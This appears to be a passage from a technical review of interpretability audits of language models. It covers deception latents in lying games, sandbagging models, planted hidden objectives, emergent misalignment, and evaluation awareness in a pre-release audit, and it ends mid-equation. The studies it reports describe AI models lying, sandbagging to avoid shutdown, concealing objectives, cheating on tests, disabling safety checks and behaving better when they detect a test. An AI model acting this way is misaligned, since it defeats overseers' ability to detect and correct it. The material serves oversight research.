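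Frequency alone predicts stability poorly. In Lim and colleagues' dictionaries, it separated stable from unstable atoms with an AUROC of 0.61. An atom's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.82. Atoms in crowded regions were more stable, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. This could be a problem for auditors, because the atoms most likely to recur may also be the hardest to tell apart on a single input.

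The number of active latents, $k$, strongly affects the stable share. In GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 lowered the share from 62% to 50%. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, raising it from 64 to 256 lowered the share from 64% to 3%. That setting is extreme because the activation vectors have only 512 dimensions. Two codes could together use 512 different atoms, enough to span the whole space, so there is little reason to expect a unique answer. Peng and colleagues allowed at most 128 active latents, in 3,072 or 4,096 dimensions. A low $k$ isn't automatically better, though, because the wrong L0 can make latents mix correlated features, and separate runs may mix them in the same way.

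The results for embedding models may not carry over to generative ones. A generative model has to predict the next token, so its activations contain more detail about word fragments and grammar, where Gerasimov and colleagues found much of the instability. Peng and colleagues suggest testing these activations next. Until someone does, the embedding results are only indirect evidence about a chatbot's deception feature.

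Researchers still disagree about how often the postulate holds. The plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic data violates it because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply there. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features with correlated strengths can also produce what look like curves and surfaces. Both accounts could be right about different parts of the same model.

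### Training dictionaries to agree

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes ConSDL, a method that has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the best sparse code under the current dictionary, readjusts the active values to undo the shrinkage from the L1 penalty, then updates the atoms. Another penalty discourages similar atoms from being active together.

On four vision and language models, ConSDL dictionaries trained from different seeds had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between matched atoms. This was 17.6% higher than the average for six SAE designs, but only 1.9% higher than the best of them. Agreement between activations was 13.3% higher than for the best design. ConSDL was no better overall at concentrating a concept in one or a few latents, and it takes more compute to train.

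A bad dictionary can also get a high agreement score. Without the similarity penalty, ConSDL's score on the vision model CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of its 12,288 atoms were near-duplicates, compared with one in the full version. In synthetic data, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true atoms. But the synthetic features occurred independently, so the data couldn't produce the shared tilt that correlated concepts cause.

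Gerasimov and colleagues found that an older option, the plain L1 penalty, left almost no unstable latents in GPT-2, but the dictionary explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK at similar sparsity. They also pooled atoms from many TopK runs, kept those most likely to recur, and briefly trained a new dictionary from them. This new dictionary reconstructed about as well as an ordinary one. However, selecting for recurrence is risky for an audit because it favours common features and could discard a rare one that matters.

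### What an auditor should repeat

An auditor with a single released dictionary can't directly observe whether a latent recurs. Lim and colleagues offer a classifier that predicts this from six statistics of one run, including crowding. It had an AUROC of 0.87 and worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. A high score means that the latent would probably recur, but it doesn't show that the latent's label is right.

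If retraining is feasible, the auditor should change the seed and preferably also the training text or its order, because runs that share these probably agree more easily. Existing dictionaries may be less independent than they look. For example, Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. A small number of runs also gives only a rough estimate of how often a latent reappears. A latent that reappears in five out of five runs could still have a true reappearance rate of only 55%, since a latent with that rate would reappear in all five about 5% of the time ($0.55^5\approx0.05$).

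The auditor should then find the closest atom in each new dictionary by signed cosine, report that match alongside the second-best match and the random null, and check that the two latents fire together on ordinary text. A good match does not show that the new latent is accurate, so the auditor also needs to run it on the same labelled inputs as the original and set its alarm threshold by the same rule.

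Comparing individual errors is more informative than comparing totals. Suppose two latents, one from each dictionary, each miss 20 of 100 deceptive texts. If the misses are unrelated, only about four texts are missed by both. If both miss the same 20, the second dictionary catches nothing the first missed, and the misses probably come from something the training runs share, such as absorption.

Repeating the original search in each new dictionary tests the audit procedure as well as the latent. If the search finds a latent that is unrelated to the original one but detects deception equally well, the auditor can still say that the activation vectors contain information about deception, but has less reason to call either latent the model's deception feature.

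A latent with no counterpart in the new dictionaries can remain in use as a detector, because its own dictionary won't change, but it still has to pass tests of sensitivity and specificity on new inputs. To learn whether the latent reflects something stable in the model, the auditor can check whether a group of latents in each new dictionary, or a probe, carries the same information.

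## Features labelled deception in a lying game

A latent labelled "deception" could appear in every dictionary and still not activate when the model lies. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *The Secret Agenda* by checking whether labelled latents activated while language models lied in a game.

### A game that rewards lying

The game is adapted from Secret Hitler, a party game about hidden loyalties. Three of the five players are Liberals and two are Fascists, one of whom is the Fascist Leader. The Fascists win if the players elect the Leader president, and the Liberals win if ten rounds pass without that happening.

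The model plays the Fascist Leader and is given a scripted history of five rounds. In round 6, three players have nominated the model, and two demand to know its party. One adds that silence will count as an admission. Telling the truth would probably lose it the election. Lying in speeches is against the rules but carries almost no risk, because nobody can check and the new president can pardon offenders.

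All 38 models tested lied at least once, though this is a weak criterion because the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. Grok 3 had the lowest rate in the paper, lying in two of ten trials (20%). All six models tested on a version that renamed the parties Snails and Slugs also lied at least once. The researchers don't claim that the lies were spontaneous, because the prompt instructs the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning.

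### Silent latents and failed steering

DeLeeuw and colleagues examined latents during the game in only two models. For a Gemma 2 model, they searched the automated labels of a Gemma Scope dictionary for words such as "deception", "dishonesty" and "falsehood". Four of the latents they found were inactive during most of the lies: "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only latent 5665, "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably.

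The paper reports no firing rates and no comparison with honest speeches. Latent 5665 may have fired because the game is about secrets, in which case it would also fire for an honest Liberal player. The news latent's inactivity is unsurprising because the game contains no news.

The researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B using a dictionary from Goodfire, an interpretability company. They chose more than 100 latents by label and set them to −1 and +1, the ends of Goodfire's scale. The model usually kept claiming to be a Snail, and sometimes its output became incoherent. Turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method could work for a simple topic.

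The appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the text. Maximising a latent labelled "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions. Maximising one labelled "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it had been honest. With so many latents and no reported number of trials, it's hard to tell whether these are real effects.

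The latents that the study names as inactive during lies are in Gemma, while the steering was done in Llama. The study therefore doesn't establish that any one latent was both inactive during lies and useless for steering.

### Trades and refusals are not lies and truths

The paper reports a more encouraging result from 149 prompts about insider trading. The researchers sorted a Llama 70B model's responses into executed trades, trades found but not executed, and refusals. They then encoded the material with two Goodfire dictionaries, one of which had no labels. When they plotted the codes with t-SNE, which places similar points close together, trades and refusals formed separate clusters.

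The paper describes this as separating deceptive from compliant responses, but an illegal trade isn't a lie. In the earlier study that supplied the scenario, the model lied afterwards, when it hid the reason for the trade from its managers. In the labelled dictionary, the latents that best separated the two groups included "Financial trading transactions" and "Trade execution code patterns". These latents may just have detected trading language. The paper reports no test on new examples.

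A fairer comparison would train a probe on all the latents, using both lies and honest speeches from the lying game. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) ran a similar test on other kinds of lies. On Gemma-2-27B, probes trained on SAE latents detected lies about as well as probes trained on the original activation vectors, or slightly worse. A dictionary can therefore retain information about lying even if no latent with an obvious label carries it.

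### Five explanations for the silence

| Explanation | Test that would tell | Did the study run it? |
|---|---|---|
| The label is wrong | Score the label on new texts, including ones where the latent fires weakly | No |
| The latent has low sensitivity | Count how often it fires on many texts that clearly fit its label | No |
| It responds to talk about deception, not to deceiving | Compare honest talk about deception with lies that don't mention it | No |
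| The researchers looked at the wrong layer or token | Record latents at several layers and at every token of the prompt and speech | Not reported |
| The model has no single deception concept | Check whether a detector for one kind of lie works on others | Only in part: the Gemma latents were also silent on selected lies from the earlier trading study |

The game's prompt allows a simple first check, because it introduces "a game of trust, deception, and dangerous elections" and describes a law against deception in speeches. A latent for talk about deception should fire on those lines. If the four latents fired there but not during the speech, the third explanation would look likely. If they fired in neither place, the label, the sensitivity or the layer would be more suspect. The paper doesn't report activations separately for the prompt and the speech.

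### Talking about deception and deceiving

A second lying game gives better evidence on this distinction. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had models play a text version of the game of the same name, in which impostors kill crewmates while pretending to be harmless. They gave a model questions with instructions to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and chose the Goodfire latents that differed most between the two instructions, rather than choosing by label. They then tested how well each latent distinguished impostors from crewmates.

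The latent labelled "Acts of deception and dishonesty" had an AUROC of 0.851. The one labelled "Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness" had an AUROC of 0.182, which means it usually gave higher readings for the crewmates. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this second latent may respond to people analysing deception, which fits a game where crewmates try to work out who is lying. An auditor searching for "deception" could easily have picked either latent and got opposite results. An honesty latent scored 0.967, though the paper doesn't make clear which role had the higher readings.

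Some labelled latents can thus do well in a lying game, but this doesn't yet prove that they detect lying. The prompt states each impostor's role and mission, so a latent could distinguish impostors from other players by responding to the role. Comparing true and false statements by the same impostor would help rule this out. Steering failed here too. Small adjustments left the impostors' behaviour unchanged, and large ones produced nonsense.

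In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which the wording of a denial doesn't reveal whether it is a lie. Two models trained to have hidden goals both deny having the same goal, but only one of them is lying. A latent that detects only the topic of deception should therefore do no better than chance. A probe that uses many layers and tokens caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The probe might still be responding to a goal familiar from training, so an auditor using this design should add honest admissions of the goal.

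### Layers, and many kinds of lie

The Goodfire dictionary covers only layer 50 of Llama's 80 layers, and the choice of layer can matter a great deal. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) looked for the latents that differed most between instructions to answer truthfully and instructions to deceive. It found one at layer 16 that was active almost only under truthful instructions, and one at layer 32 that was active almost only under deceptive instructions. An auditor who checked only layer 16 might find a latent that falls with deception but none that rises.

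The evidence is mixed on whether models represent deception as a single concept. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained Gemma 3 models to report whether they had lied. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds. Detectors transferred best between similar settings, such as two in which the model claimed to lack an ability. Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better transfer by training on 28 families of examples. Their result makes a broad lie detector plausible, but such a detector could combine many directions, so there may be no single latent that matches it.

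It is also unclear whether the game's lies should count as deception inside the model. Smith and Chughtai (2025) ask whether a model told to play a deceiver has deceptive intent or is just following instructions. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* adds that describing a model as strategically deceptive attributes beliefs and desires to it, whereas interpretability research mostly describes algorithms. A model could produce the false sentence "I am a Liberal" as a move in a game, using different latents from those it would use to mislead its operator. The game's results would then be weak evidence about how the model would mislead its operator.

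### Steering with a sandbagging label

The Goodfire dictionary has a latent labelled "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability or value for strategic advantage", which sounds like a description of sandbagging (hiding a capability). *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering with this latent could undo sandbagging.

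They gave Llama 3.3 70B 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. It got 58.6% right normally and 15.6% when the prompt told it to do badly to avoid being shut down. They then steered with 15 latents: five related to sandbagging, deception or testing, five related to expertise or following instructions, and five they considered unrelated. Recovery is the share of the lost accuracy that returns:

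$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{steered accuracy}-15.6\%}{58.6\%-15.6\%}$$

A forum post on the experiment, *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?*, gives the recovery rates below. The accuracies follow from the formula.

| Intervention | Recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Random selection probability word problems", −1 | 26.3% | 26.9% |
| The sandbagging latent, −1 | 24.7% | 26.2% |
| "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions (kaomoji)", +0.5 | 21.8% | 25.0% |
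| Telling the model that it is deployed and safe from shutdown | 83.3% | 51.4% |

The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. All three steering results are within sampling error of that. The simplest explanation is that steering disrupted the model's attempt to choose wrong answers and left it more or less guessing. The forum post also raises the possibility that steering just adds noise. Guessing would explain why an emoticon latent worked about as well as one for sandbagging.

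Nguyen and colleagues report that relevant latents accounted for 12 of the 14 best settings. That count is correct only if the probability latent, which they had picked as unrelated, is reclassified as relevant. Five hand-picked latents are also a weaker control than a large set of matched random ones.

One steering study did get a strong effect. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, gave Qwen3-4B a secret word to keep hidden and then asked for it. They used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Turning down ten units linked to secrecy made the model reveal the word in every case where it had been withholding it. However, they had kept only units for which steering flipped an answer, so some of this success was due to the selection. Turning the same units up, which should have strengthened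 the secrecy, also made the model reveal the word in half of those cases. Also, a model that keeps a secret when told to isn't necessarily lying.

### A replication with coffee and coffins

Deception is a difficult concept, so the failures above might not be typical of labels in general. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested easier concepts in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. They repeated the main demonstrations of *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B, using public dictionaries for all 32 layers.

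The basic results held up. A coffee latent fired on coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and steering with it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Other latents behaved less predictably. Steering with a tennis latent at strength 1 changed the stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at strength 2. Steering with a latent for coffee and health produced coffee at strength 5, tea at 6 and faulty grammar at 8. These examples are single continuations, so the switch to soccer could be sampling variation. They still show that one successful demonstration is poor evidence of reliable control.

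The problems with labels matter more for an audit. Layer 18 had five latents with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to fit each label and measured how strongly all five latents responded. The latent with the matching label responded most strongly for only two of the five lists, compared with one expected by chance. Three latents in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but they fired on different words and had different effects when used for steering. One also fired on "coffin", apparently because it detects the letters "coff".

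These are selected examples, so they don't give an error rate for labels. But deception is often harder to recognise in a text than coffee, so labels for deception are unlikely to be more reliable than labels for coffee.

### What a label alone supports

An auditor can use labels to choose which latents to test and which passages to read first, which helps in a dictionary of about 65,000 latents. But a label doesn't establish whether a text contains deception or whether a latent influenced the answer. An auditor who used the four silent Gemma latents as lie detectors would have missed most of the game's lies. Relying on latent 5665 instead would have caught them, but the auditor might also have accused every honest player.

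If labelled examples are available, it is better to find latents by contrasting lies with honest statements, as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso did with their pretend instructions, and read the latents' labels afterwards. The auditor should then report each latent's number and layer, and how often it fires on new lies, honest statements and honest talk about deception. Without those rates, the auditor can report only that a latent labelled "deception" fired or did not fire on a particular passage.

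## Audits of models with a planted fault

In the lying game, researchers could see that a model had lied, but they had no independent way of knowing which latents should have fired. Deliberately training a fault into a model gives a better test. The designers know what the fault is, so they can give the model to an auditor who doesn't and score the auditor's conclusions. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

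The designers of such an audit know which behaviour they trained into the model, but not which directions the model uses to produce it. A successful audit therefore shows that the evidence led the auditors to the right conclusion, but not that every latent they relied on was labelled correctly.

### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic planted an objective called reward-model sycophancy in a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and the planted objective was to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. The model developed dozens of odd habits as a result. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists some of them, including putting chocolate into every recipe, asking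 for tips and breaking coding conventions. Anyone chatting with the model might notice one of these habits, but it is harder to find the motive that links them.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective. The three that could study the model's weights and training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the successes to inspecting the latents that fired. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) says that some of the teams used SAEs to identify the behaviour and then traced it to the training data.

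This counts in favour of SAEs, because nobody had told the teams what to look for. But it doesn't show how much the latents added, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which included documents written to instil the behaviour. Measuring that would require a comparison with teams that had the same data but no SAE. However, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that agents using these autoencoders could succeed on an automated auditing benchmark without the training data.

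A small follow-up, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, applied a public SAE to a deceptive model that Anthropic had released. After correcting for the number of latents tested, it found 43 whose activity differed between responses that concealed the behaviour and those that confessed it. The difference disappeared when the analysis pooled whole conversations instead of using only the model's responses. A comparison with the base model showed that training had created some of these differences and amplified existing language patterns to produce others. The correction makes chance an unlikely explanation, but denials and confessions use different words, so some of the 43 may detect only the wording.

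### SAEs against other auditing tools

*AuditBench* compares auditing tools by giving the same agent different ones. Its 14 planted behaviours include flattery, secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. The researchers trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B in four ways, producing 56 models. Each model learned its behaviour from either demonstrations or documents describing it, then received one of two kinds of training not to confess it.

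The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always chat with the target. It investigates and then makes ten guesses, and a judge model counts the audit as a success if any guess is right. The researchers ran the audit 16 times for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
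| Fixing the start of the answer, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the second model | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

SAEs helped little on any type of target. The best tools don't use the model's internals, and they worked because a second model wrote many varied prompts.

The result is evidence against one way of using an SAE, which is to list the strongest latents on generic prompts. Most of these latents are probably just as strong in the original Llama, so the planted behaviour may be hard to spot among them. A secret loyalty that appears only in political conversations might not affect any latent on a generic prompt. The agent is also a limitation, because it ignored useful evidence from some tools, couldn't separate it from noise or failed to turn it into a hypothesis. A more capable agent might do better with the same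 list.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is less negative but less conclusive. Its auditors had to find models hiding their capabilities. They didn't use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards the researchers, who by then knew the answers, applied a Goodfire dictionary to two sandbagging models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Some of the strongest latents looked suspicious, but there were also latents for the distracting behaviours the designers had given one of the models. The researchers remained divided on whether SAEs would have helped, and warned that an auditor could still have misclassified models.

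One obstacle was that the auditors had no access to the original models, so they couldn't check which latents had changed. When an auditor has the original, comparing the two models can be effective even without a dictionary. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tested two such methods on AuditBench's models. One reduces each change in the weights to its dominant direction, where the planted behaviours were concentrated. The other amplifies differences between the two models' next-word predictions, which exposes words that the fine-tuned model would almost never output.

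### From 2.1 million latents to ten

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI made the comparison with an SAE. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave maliciously in general. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on wrong advice in one of eight areas, such as health or car maintenance. One copy trained only on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

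They trained one dictionary of 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its original training data, and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning. For each latent $i$, they computed the change in average activation on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers:

$$\Delta_i=\bar z_i(\text{after})-\bar z_i(\text{before})$$

Using one dictionary for both models rules out differences that come only from the training seed.

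The researchers ranked the latents by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10% of answers incoherent. The strongest of these, which they named "toxic persona", had the tenth-largest increase.

In ordinary text, this latent fires most strongly on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, such as quotations from villains. It also fires on jailbreaks, prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training, especially those that tell the model to play a character. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthened the ones likely to give it. Those characters also behave badly in other ways,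 which would explain why the whole model gets worse.

### Steering towards and away from the toxic persona

Adding the toxic persona atom to the original GPT-4o made it answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. The researchers had picked the ten latents for their effect on the original model, so selection could explain some of that effect. The subtraction result is a more independent check because it tests the opposite direction on several other models.

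The effect was also fairly specific. Steering with the toxic persona latent made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm latent did. Different training sets led to different mixtures of bad behaviour and different sets of active latents. No single latent reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern, so the toxic persona is a major part of the explanation but not all of it.

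Wang and colleagues describe a concurrent study in which Soligo and colleagues found such a direction without an SAE, by taking the average difference in activations between aligned and misaligned answers. Adding that vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many misaligned models less so. The SAE, however, gave Wang and colleagues readable hypotheses about the cause, and they say they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods.

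### A rise before the evaluation fails

The researchers trained models on mixtures of good and bad answers to see whether the toxic persona latent could give early warning of misalignment. The latent was substantially more active when 5% of the answers were bad, although those models scored 0% on the misalignment evaluation. Misalignment appeared in the evaluation at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code.

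"Early" here means at a low share of bad data. Each mixture produced a separate model, so the 5% model wasn't an earlier stage of the 75% one. If the 5% model really is harmless, an alarm about it is a false alarm, although it might still lead someone to check the training data.

A second experiment suggests that a rise in the toxic persona latent can reveal problems the evaluation misses. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated on tests, for example by altering or skipping them. The trained model scored 0% on the main evaluation, but it more often claimed results from tools it didn't have and more often disabled safety checks. The latent had risen in this model too, though less than in the broadly misaligned ones.

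Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on the cheating model and also found a latent that fires on conversations in which one character deceives another. Steering the original GPT-4o with it raised all three measures of misconduct, including false claims about tools. This is a better result than DeLeeuw and colleagues got in the lying game, where they chose latents by their labels. Wang and colleagues first looked for latents that had changed, then tested their effects. The experiment doesn't show how often the latent fires on lies, or on honest discussions of lying.

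### What the persona evidence establishes

The evidence is strongest that behaviour depends on the latent, because steering worked in both directions. There is also fairly good evidence that the direction belongs to the model. The same latents stood out across differently trained models, which would be surprising if they were accidents of the dictionary. But all the results come from one dictionary, and the atoms of the leading persona latents are more similar to one another than those of random latents, so a dictionary from another training run might divide the same region differently.

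Passages of ordinary text, jailbreaks and the style of steered answers all support the label, but it would be hard to check with the short-passage tests described earlier. Wang and colleagues note that many of these latents reflect properties of long stretches of text, and that the individual words that activate them often have no obvious connection to their labels.

The evidence for using the latent as a monitor is weak on sensitivity and specificity. The change in the latent's average activity separated aligned from misaligned models perfectly, even with a single prompt. But the researchers had ranked the latents partly using those misaligned models, so this result is somewhat circular. The models trained on subtly wrong advice are a better test, because the ranking didn't use them.

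Telling models apart is also easier than flagging individual texts. A latent that fires on villains' speech could fire when a well-behaved model writes a villain's lines for a novelist. An auditor using it on single conversations would need to measure how often it gives false alarms on fiction, satire and quoted abuse.

### Neurons instead of a dictionary

In November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that auditors could often work with the model's own neurons. A neuron here is a unit in one of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, not an entry of the activation vector. Its activation multiplies a fixed output vector, and the model adds the result to the activation vector. Like a latent, a neuron therefore has a rule for when it fires and a direction it adds.

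Neurons avoid some of the problems with dictionaries. A layer usually has more neurons than the activation vector has dimensions, so their output vectors are linearly dependent, as a dictionary's atoms are. But the model computes each neuron's activation itself, so no separate encoder is needed to select one of many possible codes. The model also has only one set of neurons, whereas two dictionaries trained on it can differ. A neuron can still have a bad label or miss part of a concept, and other neurons can cancel what it adds.

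The traditional objection to interpreting individual neurons is that one neuron fires on several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, answer it by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The usual automated description of the texts it fires on doesn't mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

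In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B depends mostly on strong neuron activations. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations on each pass raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also had research agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, as it was for SAE labels, because most random text is unrelated to the description.

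The main work on audits is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). In it, a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chooses neurons without labelled examples, using the passages on which each neuron fires, automated descriptions of it, and the words that its output vector promotes. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did.

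Shone and Dunlap look for planted behaviours by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, much as Wang and colleagues did with latents. They apply this to models with backdoors (behaviour that appears only after a trigger), emergent misalignment and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated output. They also build auditing methods that search the weights directly. They find that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons had already learned, which fits Wang and colleagues' account of existing personas.

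Shone and Dunlap report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours. This is weaker than claiming that neurons help more than latents would. Still, an auditor who has the weights but no suitable dictionary can reasonably start with neurons. Auditors can also check whether a finding from an SAE shows up in the neurons.

### How the planting affects the score

All these successes could overstate how well the tools would find a fault that nobody planted, because brief training on one narrow behaviour may leave an unusually clear trace. Szablewski and colleagues tested this by planting the same harmless quirks in different ways. The quirks were a belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods to build 61 models from two small base models with about a billion parameters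 each. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, since a stronger quirk would be easier to find.

The results varied greatly with the training method, and no simple ranking of methods held across quirks, tools and base models. The most realistic method, rewriting part of the model's original post-training data to include the quirk, often produced models that were harder to audit. Quirks were even harder to find in models that had learned them from another model's answers. The main results cover four tools that don't use a dictionary. The researchers also tried SAEs but left them out of the comparison because the SAEs gave little valid signal.

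AuditBench's scores also depend on how the behaviour was planted. With its best tool, the agent succeeded on more than 80% of audits when the model had learned its behaviour from documents. When the model had learned from demonstrations, the tool helped much less, and the gain largely disappeared under the stronger training against confessing. A claim that a tool "finds hidden behaviours" therefore needs a description of how they were planted.

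Every model in AuditBench also has a fault, so an agent isn't penalised for always reporting one. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors on models whose system prompts contained planted behaviours. Under simple rewards, the auditors learned to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. A reward based on comparing two investigations was more robust, but keeping false positives low also required training on models with no planted behaviour. When such models made up half of each batch, the auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 on avoiding false positives.

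The base rate matters for whole models, just as it does for texts. Suppose an audit finds half of all faults and reports a nonexistent fault in 10% of clean models. If one model in 100 has a fault of this kind, fewer than 5% of the audit's reports will be correct. Researchers can't measure the rate of false reports in clean models with a benchmark that contains none.

### Faults that nobody planted

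Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their setting was favourable. They already knew the misbehaviour, a grader could recognise it easily, and they had prompts that reliably produced it. They also had the model from just before a short, narrow round of fine-tuning, so the fault was probably one of the largest changes. In a partial test of a harder case, they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor reading those 100 might well have noticed them, but would still have needed a way to test which ones affected behaviour.

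The same paper also reports a fault that nobody planted. OpenAI had trained a version of GPT-4o for internal evaluations to answer every request, including harmful ones. It sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. The researchers discovered this behaviour because the model scored 7% on the standard misalignment evaluation, so they found it by reading answers rather than latents.

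*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift by Anthropic's interpretability team towards investigating unwanted behaviour in actual models, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Like Wang and colleagues, investigators of such incidents usually know what the model did and want to know why. But the model has been through far more training than a short fine-tune, and there is no designer who planted the fault and can confirm the explanation. Investigators have to test it by its predictions, for example by removing the supposed cause and checking whether the behaviour stops in situations they haven't yet examined.

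## Evaluation-awareness features in Anthropic's pre-release audits

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no planted fault, behaved very well on the safety tests Anthropic ran before releasing it in September 2025. But it often wrote that the scenarios looked like tests, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes how researchers used SAE latents to investigate this possibility, in what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals.

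The model might recognise a test without saying so, so excluding responses that mention a test would not solve the problem. The researchers wanted to know whether this silent recognition affected the model's behaviour, and how the model would behave without it.

### Latents that rose during training

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a model checkpoint saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They checked that reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other checkpoints. Then they ran an early checkpoint and the final one on the same sets of prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation rose between the two. Wang and colleagues had made the same kind of comparison with GPT-4o, but over a short fine-tune.

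Four latents stood out on the tests of misconduct. The table gives their ranks, with a dash where a latent was outside the top ten.

| Label | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | — |
| Rationalism and AI safety | — | 2 | — | 9 |
| Fictional content and entities | — | 7 | — | — |

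(Honeypots are invented scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave.)

An automated pipeline labelled most of the latents, but people labelled these four, using the passages that activated each latent and the words its atom promotes. None of the labels mentions a test. The labels also fit the honeypots literally, since a honeypot is a fictional, machine-written scenario about AI misconduct. The latents could therefore reflect the content of the text, even if the model has inferred nothing about its own situation.

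The rise is harder to explain that way, because both versions read the same prompts. The model's own remarks about tests can't explain it on the synthetic honeypots either, because the researchers measured activations there only on the prompts. The latents hardly changed on ordinary documents, though many did on ordinary chat questions. Most of those track the formatting of a conversation.

Still, the same top-ten lists include latents for colons in JSON files, React code and sexual roleplay. The latents' index numbers run past a million, so anyone looking for signs of test recognition had plenty to choose from. Better support comes from a method that doesn't use a dictionary, called logit diff amplification. Logits are the scores a model gives to each possible next token, and the method exaggerates the difference between a new model's logits and an old one's:

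$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}})$$

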